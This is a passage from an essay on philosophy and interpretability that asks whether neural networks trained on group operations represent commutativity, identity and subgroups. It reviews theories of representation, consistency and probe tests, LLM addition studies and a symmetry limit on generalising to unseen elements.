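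In an influential answer to Fodor, Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske argue that a state represents what it has the function of indicating, and that it keeps this function even when it goes wrong. The heart has the function of pumping blood because pumping blood explains why hearts survived natural selection, and a failing heart still has that function. Hearts also make noise, but that isn't their function because it doesn't explain why they survived. Similarly, a state could have the function of indicating horses even though cows sometimes activate it.

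This ties content to history, which has an odd consequence. Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and accidentally creating an exact copy of a person. The copy, Swampman, would behave just like the original, but its states would have no evolutionary history and so, on the classical version of the theory, no content. In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), Nicholas Shea accepts that a newly created Swampman's states would lack content. But he allows functions to come from learning as well as evolution, so those states could acquire content once Swampman had learned from its successes and failures. Shea's version suits neural networks, which are shaped by training rather than natural selection.

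The appeal to function gives a plausible answer for $D_{30}$. To combine two elements of a dihedral group, a network has to take account of which ones are flips, because a flip reverses the direction in which an angle counts. It doesn't need to compute whether they commute. If training shaped a state because the state helped produce correct products, its function is probably to distinguish turns from flips.

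However, a state's function cannot distinguish between properties that always go together. The even numbers in $C_{100}$ are also the numbers produced by doubling, and the numbers that give 0 when 50 copies are added together. A state that is useful for tracking one of these properties is equally useful for tracking the others. Training history can therefore support the claim that a state tracks these 50 numbers, but it can't show that the state represents them *as* even or *as* a subgroup.

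A reader's comment on the dialogue rejects the appeal to function and proposes judging a state by the predictions it leads to. If someone confidently expects to see a horse when the light comes on and then sees a cow, they were wrong. If they expected a brown coat or black-and-white patches with equal probability, "horse or cow at night" describes their state correctly. This proposal has the advantage of not depending on history, and it fits Harding's tests, which also examine a state's effect on the output. It still needs a standard for good and bad outputs, which the operation table provides for a group network.

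Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, use Fodor's problem and the appeal to function to criticise the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues put forward in 2024. The hypothesis holds that as different models improve, their internal states become more alike because they are all approaching the structure of a single reality. The evidence comes from measuring how similar each model's states are for every pair of inputs, then comparing these similarities across models. Landau and Keren accept that this can show that two models organise information in similar ways. But similarity is another form of correlation, so it can't show why a state has one content and not another, or distinguish a correct representation from an error.

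Gröger and colleagues (2026) challenge the evidence on technical grounds. They found that larger models offer more opportunities for chance correlations, and that many of the reported similarities disappeared after they controlled for this, though some local ones remained. The philosophical objection would stand even if every similarity were genuine. Within a single network, the states for 37 + 85 and 85 + 37 might be similar because the network treats the order as irrelevant, or only because both lead to 22.

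### Content from shared structure

On another view, a representation gets its content by sharing the structure of what it represents. A street map works because distances between its marks correspond to distances between places. Baker and colleagues note that philosophers call this format iconic, while machine learning researchers use the term equivariance. In a network trained on $C_{100}$, the embeddings of the 100 numbers might lie in order around a circle, so that adding 5 corresponds to a turn of 18 degrees. This approach looks promising for abstract properties because relations among states could mirror relations among elements even if no single state stood for the relation.

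A structural account of representation faces an old objection, first raised against a theory of physics. *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (Culcu, 2025) credits Bertrand Russell with introducing structural realism. Russell argued in 1927 that science reveals only the structure of reality. The mathematician Max Newman replied the following year that this would tell us almost nothing. If a collection has enough members, one can define a relation on them with any structure one likes. Knowing only that some relation with a certain structure exists therefore tells us little more than how many members there are.

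Groups illustrate Newman's point. We can take any 100 different vectors from an untrained network and label them 0 to 99 in any order. If we define the combination of two vectors as the vector whose label is the sum of their labels modulo 100, the vectors have exactly the structure of $C_{100}$. If we instead label them with the 50 turns and 50 flips of $D_{50}$ and combine them by that group's rule, they have the structure of a group that isn't commutative. This works for any 100 different vectors, so we learn nothing about the network from it.

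The usual reply is that only some relations count, such as distances between the vectors or transformations that the network itself carries out. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, a "World Model"?, build a restriction of this kind into a definition. Let $\alpha$ be the process that turns a state of the world into an input, and $f_1$ the part of the network that turns the input into an internal state. The internal state contains a world model if there are two simple functions, $\varphi$ and $g$, such that

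$$\varphi = g \circ f_1 \circ \alpha$$

In other words, applying $\varphi$ directly to the world gives the same simplified picture as running the network up to that layer and then applying $g$. In a group network, the "world" could be the ordered pair of elements and the picture could be whether both belong to a subgroup. If $g$ could be any function, one could choose it first and define $\varphi$ as the result, so any network would satisfy the definition. Li and colleagues therefore require both functions to come from classes of simple functions chosen in advance, often linear functions for $g$.

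Even linear functions can be too permissive. Kvinge's transformers have only 100 elements and embeddings of 1,000 numbers, so a linear function can almost always map the embeddings to any 100 points. It could therefore produce a perfect circle, or any other arrangement, from the random embeddings of an untrained network. Requiring a linear function is a much stricter test for the 10,000 internal states that correspond to pairs of elements, because linear functions of 1,000 numbers cannot fit every possible labelling of so many states. When the sizes of the spaces raise such doubts, Li and colleagues suggest comparing against random transformations of the input.

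Further conditions exclude trivial cases. A world model is *learned* only if no comparably simple function could compute it directly from the input, and *emergent* only if no such function could compute it from the output. "Emergent" here doesn't mean that the world model appeared suddenly during training.

These conditions are hard to meet for subgroups. As Kvinge and colleagues point out, an MLP's one-hot input already makes it easy to tell whether both elements belong to a subgroup, so a model of membership isn't learned in this sense. The parity of the answer can't be read linearly from the input, because it depends on whether the two numbers have the same parity. But it can be read from the output, so a model of it isn't emergent.

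The two input numbers in $C_{100}$ are in the same coset of the 20-element subgroup if they leave the same remainder when divided by 5. Being in the same coset satisfies both conditions. A linear classifier can't detect it from one-hot inputs, and the answer doesn't determine it, because 1 + 6 and 0 + 7 both give 7, but only 1 and 6 leave the same remainder. If researchers found this property in a network's internal states, it would be harder to dismiss as a by-product of the input or the answer.

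Finally, a world model is *causal* if it predicts some aspect of the output that varies. Li and colleagues' example is a neuron that tracked sentiment in a network trained to continue product reviews. When the experimenters fixed the neuron at one value, the network wrote negative text, and at another value it wrote positive text. The neuron influenced the sentiment of the text without determining each letter.

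### Explanation and standards for belief

William Ramsey argued for a different requirement in *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), that calling a state a representation must explain something that calling it a cause does not. When someone pulls a gun's trigger, the firing pin moves and sets off the cartridge. The pin carries information about the trigger and plays a causal role, but saying that it represents the trigger adds nothing to the explanation. Ramsey thought that map-like states were better candidates, because a system that uses a map succeeds or fails depending on how well the map matches the territory. Harding also connects representation with explanation, requiring a representational claim to support statements such as "if the system had not represented this property, it would have failed."

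Ramsey's requirement is hard to meet in small networks, where the weights already predict every output, so a claim about representation must explain a pattern that is hard to see from the weights alone. If one state in a network trained on $D_{30}$ represented whether an element was a flip, an error in that state would explain why the network got many products wrong in the same way, by adding angles it should have subtracted. A high probe score alone would not explain such a pattern.

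Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, set out four requirements for belief-like representations in language models, each of which a model can meet to some degree. Readings of the internal states should be accurate on questions where the model ought to have true beliefs, and coherent, so that a sentence and its negation don't both come out true. The same method of reading should work across different subjects, which they call uniformity. The model should also use the representation in producing its output.

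A probe's accuracy isn't enough to show that a model represents truth. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes to tell true statements from false ones, using data that contained no negated sentences. In later experiments on a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40 and 60% once the data included negations, even when the probes had been trained on some other negated sentences. The probes had apparently found something that coincided with truth in the original data. Coherence alone is also too weak a test, because properties such as being believed by most Westerners can satisfy it nearly as well as truth does.

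The requirement of coherence can be adapted to subgroups, even though no one would say that a group network has beliefs. If a tester's method classifies 36 and 84 as members, it should also classify their sum as a member, and it should classify 36 the same way whether it comes first or second. The method could also be accurate for an arbitrary list of 50 numbers, but the sums of numbers on that list would often fall outside it. Checking whether the classifications of elements and their sums are consistent would therefore come closer than accuracy alone to showing that the network treats the set as a subgroup.

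### Properties of inputs and properties of operations

The accounts above mostly concern properties that hold for some inputs and not for others, such as subgroup membership. Commutativity doesn't vary this way in a network trained only on $C_{100}$, because every input comes from the same commutative operation. If $Z$ is whether the operation is commutative, then $Z$ is constant, so $H(Z) = 0$ and $I(Z;h) = 0$ whatever the internal state $h$. A probe could still score 100%, but only by outputting "commutative" every time, regardless of the state.

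A constant also fails Harding's other two criteria, since the network can't use information that its states don't carry, and states must carry some information to misrepresent anything. Baker and colleagues' Level 1 excludes constants by definition. A constant fails Li and colleagues' test for a learned model too, because a function that ignores the input could produce it.

The same reasoning applies to subgroups and the identity. A state can carry information about whether an element is even, because that varies from one element to another, but not about the fact that the even numbers form a subgroup, which doesn't vary. Similarly, a state can carry information about whether an input contains 0, which is true of 199 of the 10,000 inputs, but not about the fact that 0 is the identity.

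"The network represents commutativity" could therefore mean that the network's outputs respect the property, that one mechanism makes them respect it, or that some state stands for the property and varies with whether it holds. The table compares these three claims for commutativity and for membership of a subgroup.

| Claim | Commutativity in $C_{100}$ | Membership of a subgroup | Which of Harding's criteria can it meet? |
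|---|---|---|---|
| The outputs respect the property | Both orders give the same answer | Two members always give a member | None, because it concerns outputs alone |
| One mechanism produces this respect | One process handles both orders | One process ensures that two members give a member | Information and use, for whatever the mechanism works on |
| A state stands for the property | Impossible, because the property never varies | Possible | All three |

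The claim about mechanism is the strongest claim that can be true of a network trained on one commutative group. Commutativity is constant in such a network, but the *order* of the two numbers varies, so a tester can look for information about it. Once we know that the numbers are 37 and 85, their order adds one bit of information. The sorting counter discards this bit at its first step but keeps the two numbers.

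In a trained network, the corresponding sign would be a state that distinguishes 37 and 85 from 36 and 86, which have the same sum, but doesn't reveal which number came first. A state that contained only the answer would also lack the order, so it wouldn't be evidence of a shared mechanism. A state might also contain the order without that information affecting later layers, and the network could then still be handling both orders together. Harding's criterion of use, applied to order instead of commutativity, is the relevant test in that case.

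A shared mechanism can come from training or from the network's design. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) studies a two-layer network that has separate input weights for the first and second elements, because its task includes non-commutative groups. Kvinge's MLPs also have separate first-layer weights for the two positions. If training on $C_{100}$ made the two sets of weights equal, every internal state would be the same for both orders, and the network would have learned the symmetry that is built into some other designs.

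If a network's embeddings lie around a circle and it adds by turning, the arrangement mirrors addition modulo 100, including the fact that two turns can come in either order. This is a fair reason to say that the network represents the operation. A defender of structural representation might argue that the arrangement also represents commutativity, without a separate state for it. But the plain counter also adds correctly without treating the two orders together, so calling the arrangement a representation of commutativity adds nothing unless the network also uses the fact that order is irrelevant.

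A state can stand for commutativity only if commutativity varies in the experiment. One way to vary it is to use pairs of elements from a non-commutative group. In $S_5$, 840 of the 14,400 ordered pairs commute, so a state could carry information about whether a given pair does. Another way is to train a single network on several operations, such as those of $C_{100}$ and $D_{50}$, using the same 100 symbols. If a marker indicated which operation to apply, it would also reveal whether the operation was commutative. A better design would give the network a sample of products from an unfamiliar operation and have it complete others. Kvinge and colleagues did none of this, so their results bear on whether outputs respect commutativity and whether one mechanism is responsible, but can't show that any state stands for commutativity.

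## Consistency tests on outputs

Consistency tests are meant to measure whether a network's answers to the two orders of a sum are linked, which its mistakes during training can show. The counts and chance levels below are direct calculations unless a source is cited. They assume, as before, that the network trains on a random 80% of the sums in $C_{100}$.

### Symmetric consistency and its control

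Kvinge and colleagues define symmetric consistency on the set $S$ of pairs whose two orders are both in the test set:

$$\text{symmetric consistency} = \frac{\#\{((a,b),(b,a)) \in S : f(a,b) = f(b,a)\}}{|S|}$$

Here $f(a,b)$ is the network's answer to $a * b$, correct or not. If the network outputs 23 for both 37 + 85 and 85 + 37, the pair counts as consistent. A perfectly accurate network scores 1, because both answers equal the correct sum. A high score late in training may therefore reflect only high accuracy.

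As a control, the team also measured equal-value consistency, which is how often the network gives the same answer to different problems that have the same correct answer. For example, 37 + 85 and 40 + 82 both equal 22. A more accurate network scores higher on both measures, so accuracy alone can't explain a gap between them.

The paper plots both measures for five transformers trained on $C_{100}$. Both start high, because in the first few passes through the data the networks tend to give the same wrong answer to every problem. Both then fall, but equal-value consistency falls much further. Finally, both climb to nearly 1, with symmetric consistency rising faster.

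The true gap may be somewhat larger than the plotted one, because the definition of equal-value consistency, as written, doesn't exclude reversed pairs. These would make up roughly a fifth of its comparisons and bring the two measures closer together.

### How much agreement to expect by chance

Suppose a network gets a share $p$ of its sums right, its errors on the two orders are independent, and its wrong answers are spread evenly over the 99 possibilities. The two answers then agree with probability

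$$p^2 + \frac{(1-p)^2}{99}$$

If a model is 60% accurate in each order and its answers in the two orders are independent, they will agree on about 36% of pairs, nearly always because both are right. Only agreement above that level suggests a link between the two orders.

Uneven errors raise the chance level. If every wrong answer were too high or too low by exactly one, with equal probability, the same network's answers would agree 44% of the time. Equal-value consistency would rise too, so it is a better baseline than the formula.

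The two orders of a sum can agree on the correct answer or on the same wrong answer. If a network with 60% accuracy always got both orders right or both wrong, but its wrong answers were unrelated, its symmetric consistency would be about 60%. Anything higher would have to come from pairs in which both answers are wrong and identical. These pairs are the most informative, because matching correct answers can be explained by the network having learned those sums.

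### Whether the gap shows a distinct mechanism

Kvinge and colleagues suggest that the networks may use a different mechanism to make $a * b$ and $b * a$ agree from the one that makes other problems with equal values agree. They add that such a mechanism can count as evidence of a concept of commutativity.

A simpler explanation is that 37 + 85 and 85 + 37 contain the same two numbers, as well as having the same answer. Equal-valued problems share a number only when one is the reverse of the other, because if $a + b = a + c$ then $b = c$. The control therefore can't separate the effect of reversing a sum from the effect of reusing its numbers.

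Suppose a network adds perfectly but misreads its inputs. It reads each number as one too low, correct or one too high, with equal probability, and always misreads a given number in the same way. If it reads 37 as 38 and 85 correctly, it answers 23 to both 37 + 85 and 85 + 37. Its accuracy is 33% and its symmetric consistency is 100%, but its equal-value consistency is only about 23%. This large gap between the two consistency scores arises even though nothing in the network treats the two orders together. The plain counter described earlier, which uses a separate process for each order, would show the same gap if it misread numbers in this way.

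This explanation is plausible for transformers, which use the same embedding for 37 in both places. It is less plausible for the MLPs, which have separate input weights for the two places and could misread 37 differently in each. If these misreadings were unrelated, the imaginary network's symmetric consistency would also be about 23%. A gap in the MLPs would therefore be better evidence of something learned than the gap in the five transformers.

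The plotted gap shows that the two orders of a sum, a + b and b + a, are linked in these transformers, but the link could come from how they encode single numbers.

### Whether learning one order helps with the other

A sharper test uses the sums that symmetric consistency leaves out. The test set contains about 1,980 sums of two different numbers. For about 396 of them, the reverse is also in the test set, and symmetric consistency depends on these. The network has seen the reverse of the other 1,584 in training. The half table described earlier, which stores each pair of numbers only once, would get all 1,584 right and could only guess at the 396.

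The test compares accuracy on these two sets of problems while the network is still learning. Kvinge and colleagues don't report this comparison, though it needs no new training, only a record of which sums were in the training set. The table gives the expected results for four kinds of network.

| What the network has learned | Accuracy when the reverse is in training | Accuracy when it isn't |
|---|---|---|
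| Each ordered sum separately | 1% | 1% |
| Each sum, plus the fact that order doesn't matter | 100% | 1% |
| A general rule, with 60% accuracy so far | 60% | 60% |
| A complete general rule | 100% | 100% |

Misread numbers can't produce a difference here, because each number appears in about 159 training sums and one more sum hardly affects how well the network learns the number itself. The sets are also large enough to compare on a single network. At about 60% accuracy, the difference between the sets has a standard error under 3 percentage points, so a difference of 10 points would be clear.

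A difference would show that learning one order helps with the other, which is the kind of evidence from learning that Evans had in mind. But the difference could still come from the network's design, because a transformer that has barely learned to use position will treat a sum and its reverse alike. As a control, the tester could train the same transformer on $D_{50}$, which also has 100 elements but in which 7,200 of the 10,000 ordered pairs don't commute. The tester would then count how often the network wrongly answers an unseen $a * b$ from those pairs with the product it learned for $b * a$. If the network often makes this mistake early in training, its design probably explains much of the benefit in $C_{100}$ as well.

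Equal accuracy on the two sets would not be evidence against a shared mechanism. A network that worked like the sorting counter would use the same process for both orders of a sum, but it could solve a sum without having seen its reverse.

A model that learns to solve a problem with the operands in one order doesn't automatically solve it with them swapped. In *Unraveling Arithmetic in Large Language Models* (2024), a model trained on 3,000 examples built from the integers modulo 7 learned its whole training set but did poorly on new problems that tested commutativity. It needed between 10,000 and 20,000 examples to pass 99% accuracy on them. The model did no better with the plus sign than with the symbol $\oplus$, which suggests it learned the property from the examples and not from familiarity with addition.

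### Accuracy on identity and subgroup problems

The other two properties require a different comparison. Someone who knows that $e$ is the identity can solve $g * e$ and $e * g$ without knowing anything else about $g$. Kvinge and colleagues therefore looked for a point in training when accuracy on these problems rose above overall accuracy, but found none in any of their experiments.

This test is not very sensitive in $C_{100}$. Only about 40 of the 199 problems that involve the identity are in the test set. At 60% accuracy, a score based on 40 problems has a standard error of nearly 8 percentage points, so a modest advantage could easily go unnoticed in one network. Larger groups allow a better measurement because they have more identity problems. $C_{512}$ has 1,023, with about 205 in the test set, so a large advantage should have been visible there.

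The small number of identity problems may also explain the result. Kvinge and colleagues point out that commutativity can simplify every problem in the table, but the identity simplifies only $2|G| - 1$ of the $|G|^2$ problems, where $|G|$ is the size of the group. A network gains little by learning a special rule for so few cases.

A network may not need a special rule for adding 0. If it adds by turning around a circle, adding 0 is a turn of zero degrees, and the general method handles it like any other number. Accuracy on sums that include 0 would then track overall accuracy exactly, even though the network treats 0 as the group's identity. Comparing the two accuracies can reveal a separate shortcut for 0, but the lack of a shortcut doesn't show that the network has failed to learn what 0 does.

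Accuracy on pairs of subgroup members also tracked overall accuracy across all groups, subgroups, designs and training settings. This result is more precise than the one for the identity, because the even numbers in $C_{100}$ alone give 2,500 problems, about 500 in the test set. The networks probably did not learn the subgroup first and then extend it to the whole group, as a person might.

But there is no strong reason to expect a network that distinguishes even numbers from odd ones to find even numbers easier to add. Its wrong answers may be more informative. The correct answer to 36 + 84 modulo 100 is 20, and 49 of the 99 possible wrong answers are even. If 90% of the network's wrong answers to sums with even answers were also even, it would very likely be tracking whether the answer is even. The same method works for the subgroup of multiples of 5. About 19% of the possible wrong answers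 have the correct remainder on division by 5, so a much higher rate among the network's errors would suggest that it identifies the answer's coset separately from the answer itself. Kvinge and colleagues report only accuracy, which does not distinguish between wrong answers.

### Order effects in language models

Large language models also make mistakes in addition, so researchers can test them for consistency. Unlike the group networks, they receive numbers as digits and were trained on text containing a lot of arithmetic. Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Do PhD-level LLMs Truly Grasp Elementary Addition?*, gave models 100,000 addition problems that included both $A + B$ and $B + A$ for each pair of numbers. They counted a violation of commutativity when a model consistently got one order right and the other wrong over ten attempts.

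The table lists the five models with reported counts. The last column shows how many of the 50,000 pairs would have exactly one correct answer on a single attempt if success in one order were independent of success in the other. For a model with accuracy $p$, the expected share of pairs is $2p(1-p)$.

| Model | Accuracy | Violations found | Mismatches expected from unrelated orders |
|---|---|---|---|
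| Llama 3.3 70B | 79.6% | 1,771 | 16,200 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 83.7% | 1,086 | 13,700 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 66.3% | 801 | 22,300 |
| Llama 3 70B | 69.2% | 432 | 21,300 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 87.5% | 278 | 11,000 |

The last two columns measure different things. A pair counts as a violation only if the model gets the sum right on all ten attempts in one order and wrong on all ten in the other. If Llama 3.3 had the same 80% chance of success on every attempt at every sum, this would almost never happen. Its 1,771 violations are therefore real effects of order, not random slips, but they make up only 3.5% of the pairs. The count also doesn't measure how closely success in one order is tied to success in the other, which depends on the many sums that a model gets right on only some attempts.

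Yan and colleagues conclude that the models rely on memorised patterns specific to one order of the numbers. However, a model that followed the same faulty procedure for both orders could also give two different wrong answers. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, tested newer models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on sums of numbers with up to 100 digits. They traced most of the errors to carrying mistakes or misaligned columns. In most of the models, a misalignment nearly always shifted the *first* number to the left. A shift of one place turns 555,555 + 123,456 (correct answer 679,011) into 5,679,006, but turns 123,456 + 555,555 into 1,790,115.

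Bie and colleagues did not compare $A + B$ with $B + A$, so their study doesn't show whether the violations persist in newer models. The counts above describe models released in 2024 and may not hold for the models of late 2026. Tools also complicate such a test. Gemini 2.5 Pro was much more accurate when it could run code because it usually calculated the sum with a short program, so the consistency of its answers would mostly reflect the program.

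A low violation count can also mean that a model gets most answers wrong. When Yan and colleagues replaced the digits with unfamiliar symbols, Llama 3.3's violations fell from 1,771 to 81, but its accuracy fell from 80% to 4%. A pair with two wrong answers never counts as a violation, even if the answers differ, whereas symmetric consistency would count differing answers as a disagreement.

### Addition with renamed digits

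Yan and colleagues replaced digits with symbols to test whether models had learned the rules of addition or only patterns among familiar digits. They argue that a model that has learned the rules should be able to add when *d* stands for 1, *a* for 2 and so on. Without further training, every model they tested with both digits and symbols was much less accurate with symbols.

| Model | Ordinary digits | Renamed digits |
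|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.8% | 7.5% |
| GPT-4o | 93.4% | 9.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.9% | 16.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.2% | 56.0% |

The abstract and conclusion describe a collapse to 7.5% or less, but not all of the paper's results fit that description. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reasons at length before answering, still solved more than half of the renamed sums.

The test requires more than knowledge of addition. The prompt defined the symbols by listing 55 one-digit sums and gave two worked examples. A model had to look up each column in that list, keep long strings of letters aligned and carry correctly. The list also gave each sum of two different symbols in only one order, so a model that needed $u + d$ had to find it under $d + u$. A low score doesn't show which of these steps caused the failure. *Semantic Deception* (2025) presents the sums in contexts with increasingly misleading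 associations, which could help to separate some of the possible causes.

Extra training on one notation did not carry over to the other. After Yan and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B further on ordinary digits, it scored 97% on ordinary digits and 0% on renamed ones. When they trained it on renamed digits instead, it scored 31% on renamed digits, and its score on ordinary ones fell from 83% to 0%. What the model learned was therefore tied to the symbols. This test can't be applied to the group networks after training, because their inputs include no way to define a new symbol.

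A model can have information about a problem without reliably applying the rule that solves it. Llama 3 8B got only 33% of sums right in the tests by Yan and colleagues, yet *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) found that information about different aspects of an addition problem became readable at different layers of the model. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) found that a better internal representation of numbers did not stop accuracy from collapsing on longer numbers.

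### Different histories that lead to the same state

The tests so far compare single answers. Vafa, Chen and colleagues, in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), compare all the continuations a model allows after different histories. Their method applies to systems with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them, such as a board game or a street map. If two histories lead to the same state, the model should allow exactly the same continuations after each. If they lead to different states, the model should allow some continuation after one but not the other.

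This gives two scores. For *compression*, the tester picks two histories that lead to the same state and looks for a continuation that the model accepts after only one of them. The score is the share of cases with no such continuation. For *distinction*, the tester picks histories that lead to different states and checks whether the model recognises the continuations that distinguish them. Both scores are necessary because a model that accepted every continuation after every history would score perfectly on compression, just as the group networks score high on symmetric consistency when they give every problem the same answer.

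Checking only whether a model's next step is valid can be misleading. Vafa and colleagues describe a version of Connect Four in which players keep dropping discs into seven columns until the board is full. With 1,000 rows, a model that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, even though it keeps no record of the board.

In their main experiment, they trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. Nearly all the next turns the models predicted were legal, and a probe could recover the current intersection from their internal states more than 90% of the time. Yet a model trained on shortest routes scored only 0.10 on compression, so it usually treated two routes to the same place as if they led to different places. A model trained on random routes scored 0.50.

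These failures, which the test on outputs exposed and the probe missed, had practical consequences. When the experimenters forced a random detour at 1% of the turns, the share of valid routes from the shortest-route model fell from 99% to 69%. At 10% of the turns, it fell to 8%, while the model trained on random routes still produced valid routes every time.

The sums 37 + 85 and 85 + 37 give the same running total. If a network could add longer lists of numbers, a tester could add the same third number to both lists and check whether the answers still agreed. The networks in Kvinge and colleagues' study accept only two elements, so this test would require new training. It would also need the same control as before, such as 40 + 82, which reaches the same total with different numbers. A network that encoded only the running total would pass for all three sums, so passing would not show anything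 specific about order.

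## Tests with elements the network has never seen

A person can tell that 2,483,402 + 5,840,202 equals 5,840,202 + 2,483,402 without having worked with either number before. Kvinge and colleagues use this example to explain why generalisation is a mark of having a concept. They say concepts are valuable because they let us reason about cases we have not met. This holds even for meaningless symbols. Someone who learns only that *blick* is a number knows that *blick* + 5 equals 5 + *blick* and that *blick* + 0 is *blick*, which they could not work out from memorised sums.

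Kvinge's team therefore tested their networks on elements that never appeared as inputs in training. Unless a source is named, the counts and probability limits below are direct calculations, and the controls are proposals.

### The two tests and their results

To test for commutativity, the tester removes from the training set every problem that contains a chosen element $g'$. In $C_{100}$ this is 199 of the 10,000 problems. After training, the tester measures symmetric consistency on the removed problems by comparing the answers to $g' * g$ and $g * g'$ for each $g$. To test for the identity, the tester removes several elements, $g'_1, \dots, g'_t$, and counts how often the network gives the correct answer, $g'_j$, to $g'_j * e$ and $e * g'_j$.

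The paper plots the agreement for five transformers trained on $C_{100}$. As on ordinary test problems, the agreement starts high and then falls, but here it never recovers. It stays above $1/|G|$, or 1% in $C_{100}$, the rate Kvinge and colleagues would expect from independent guesses, so they list the test as evidence that the networks captured commutativity. In the identity test, none of their models reliably gave the right answer.

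### What the network receives when an element is new

An MLP has a separate input unit for each element in each place. If 37 never appears in training, its units are never switched on, so the training examples never adjust their weights. Tupper and Shahriari (2016), in *Which Learning Algorithms Can Generalize Identity-Based Rules to Novel Inputs?*, credit the psychologist Gary Marcus with observing that such weights keep their random starting values. Weight decay may shrink them towards zero, but it can't make them informative. The same is true of a transformer's input embedding for 37. The network's answer to 37 + 85 therefore depends mainly on 85.

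If the network relies on 85 alone, it will probably do worse than random guessing on 37 + 85. The correct answer, modulo 100, is 22, which the network has never had to give with 85 in second place. Adding 85 to the other 99 numbers gives every other possible answer.

A test with an element the network has never seen is harder than the situation Evans described. His speaker could understand *Ga* on first hearing it, but only after learning *a* and *G* from other sentences, whereas the network has had no chance to learn *a*.

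### What agreement between the two orders shows

In the commutativity test, unlike in ordinary symmetric consistency, accuracy can't explain why the network's answers agree, because the network had no way to learn the right answers. The test would also distinguish two mechanisms described earlier. A network with a full table has separate empty entries for 37 + 85 and 85 + 37. If it fills each with a random guess, the two answers agree 1% of the time. A network with a half table has one empty entry for both orders, so if it fills that entry once and keeps the value, its answers always agree.

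A trained network's design affects the result, though. A transformer uses the same vector for an element in both places, so one that makes little use of order will often give the same answer to both problems, whatever group it was trained on.

An MLP has the opposite bias, because its random weights for 37 are different in each place. Even if training made the two places equivalent for the other 99 numbers, 37 would still contribute a different vector in each, and the answers could differ for that reason alone. Setting both sets of weights for 37 to zero before the test would remove this problem.

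The chance level of $1/|G|$ is also too low if the guesses cluster. If $p_k$ is the share of problems with $g'$ first that receive the answer $k$, and $q_k$ is the share with $g'$ second, unrelated answers agree at a rate of

$$\sum_k p_k q_k$$

If both sets of guesses are spread evenly over the same 10 of the 100 answers, they agree 10% of the time. It is plausible that the guesses cluster like this, because every problem in the test contains the same unfamiliar vector. The problem $g' * g'$ also always agrees with itself, and counting it raises the chance level in $C_{100}$ from 1% to about 2%.

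A better baseline, which needs no further training, is the agreement between answers to many mismatched pairs of sums, such as 37 + 85 and 12 + 37. If the network's guesses cluster, this baseline rises as much as the agreement between true reversals.

To check whether the transformer's architecture affects the result, the tester could again train it on $D_{50}$, this time leaving out one flip. Only four of the 100 elements commute with that flip, so the two orders should usually get different answers. If agreement still exceeded the mismatched baseline by as much as in $C_{100}$, the excess would probably come from the architecture.

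The failure to recover is arguably more informative than the small excess over 1%, because a transformer that had learned to ignore order completely would give the same answer to both orders of any two vectors, trained or untrained. The five transformers did not do this, so when the two orders agree for familiar numbers, that must depend partly on the embeddings learned for those numbers.

But low agreement doesn't rule out a shared mechanism for familiar numbers. The sorting counter uses one process for both orders of every familiar sum, yet it couldn't reliably sort a symbol it had never seen.

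### Why the identity test may be impossible to pass

A person can answer *blick* + 0 by repeating the word. The group networks can't do the same with 37 unless something connects its input symbol to its output symbol. Training problems such as 85 + 0 = 85 make that connection for 85, but the test removes all such problems for 37.

In 1998, Marcus similarly asked whether networks that had learned to copy binary numbers could copy ones with a 1 in a position that had always been 0 in training. *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap* (2021) points out that the input and output spaces are distinct even when they have the same number of dimensions, so there need not be a single function between them that counts as "the identity".

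This implies a limit on accuracy, by a symmetry argument adapted from a theorem of Tupper and Shahriari. They showed that if swapping two symbols changes neither the training data nor how the learning procedure works, the trained system must treat the symbols alike on average.

Suppose that $u_1, \dots, u_t$ never appear as inputs in training, and let $\sigma$ swap $u_1$ and $u_2$ wherever they occur as inputs, leaving the answers alone. Since neither symbol occurs as an input in the training set $D$, $\sigma(D) = D$. The learning procedure doesn't favour either symbol, because their weights start from the same random distribution and the optimiser follows the same rule for both. Writing $P_D(k \mid x)$ for the probability, over random training runs, that a network trained on $D$ answers $k$ to problem $x$, we get

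$$P_D(k \mid u_1 * e) = P_{\sigma(D)}(k \mid u_2 * e) = P_D(k \mid u_2 * e)$$

The same holds for every pair of unseen symbols, so all $t$ problems share one distribution of answers, $q(k)$. But each has a different correct answer. The expected accuracy is therefore

$$\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} q(u_i) \le \frac{1}{t}$$

With two held-out elements the network can't average more than 50%, and with ten it can't average more than 10%. There is no reason to expect a real network to reach these limits.

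If only one element is missing, the limit is 100%, so the proof doesn't exclude success. A reasoner could work out the answer by elimination, matching the only symbol that never appears as an input to the only element left over. But the network would have to encode this conclusion in the missing symbol's weights, which no training example adjusts.

The same limit applies to $u_i * g$ for any other familiar element $g$, because those problems also have $t$ different answers. A network could have learned the identity perfectly among familiar elements and still fail the test, for the same reason it fails on the unseen element's other problems. The negative result is therefore almost no evidence about the identity in particular.

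Tupper and Shahriari trained networks with one to three hidden layers to accept two-letter words with matching letters, such as AA, and to reject words such as AB. They left Y and Z out of the training words. Over 40 runs, networks with one-hot inputs and a single hidden layer gave AA an average score near 1 but gave YY and ZZ only about 0.3, no higher than YZ or ZY. More layers did not help. Giving each letter a random 26-digit binary code raised the scores for YY and ZZ, but raised those for YZ and ZY just as much.

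People do much better on such rules. *Modelling Identity Rules with Neural Networks* (2018) recounts Marcus's finding that seven-month-old infants already recognise sequences by their pattern of repeated items. The paper also reports that several standard network designs failed to learn general rules of this kind, but succeeded when given extra structure that explicitly compares the inputs. A network can therefore fail on unseen symbols because of its design, even when the training data illustrate the rule well.

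### What shared input and output vectors would change

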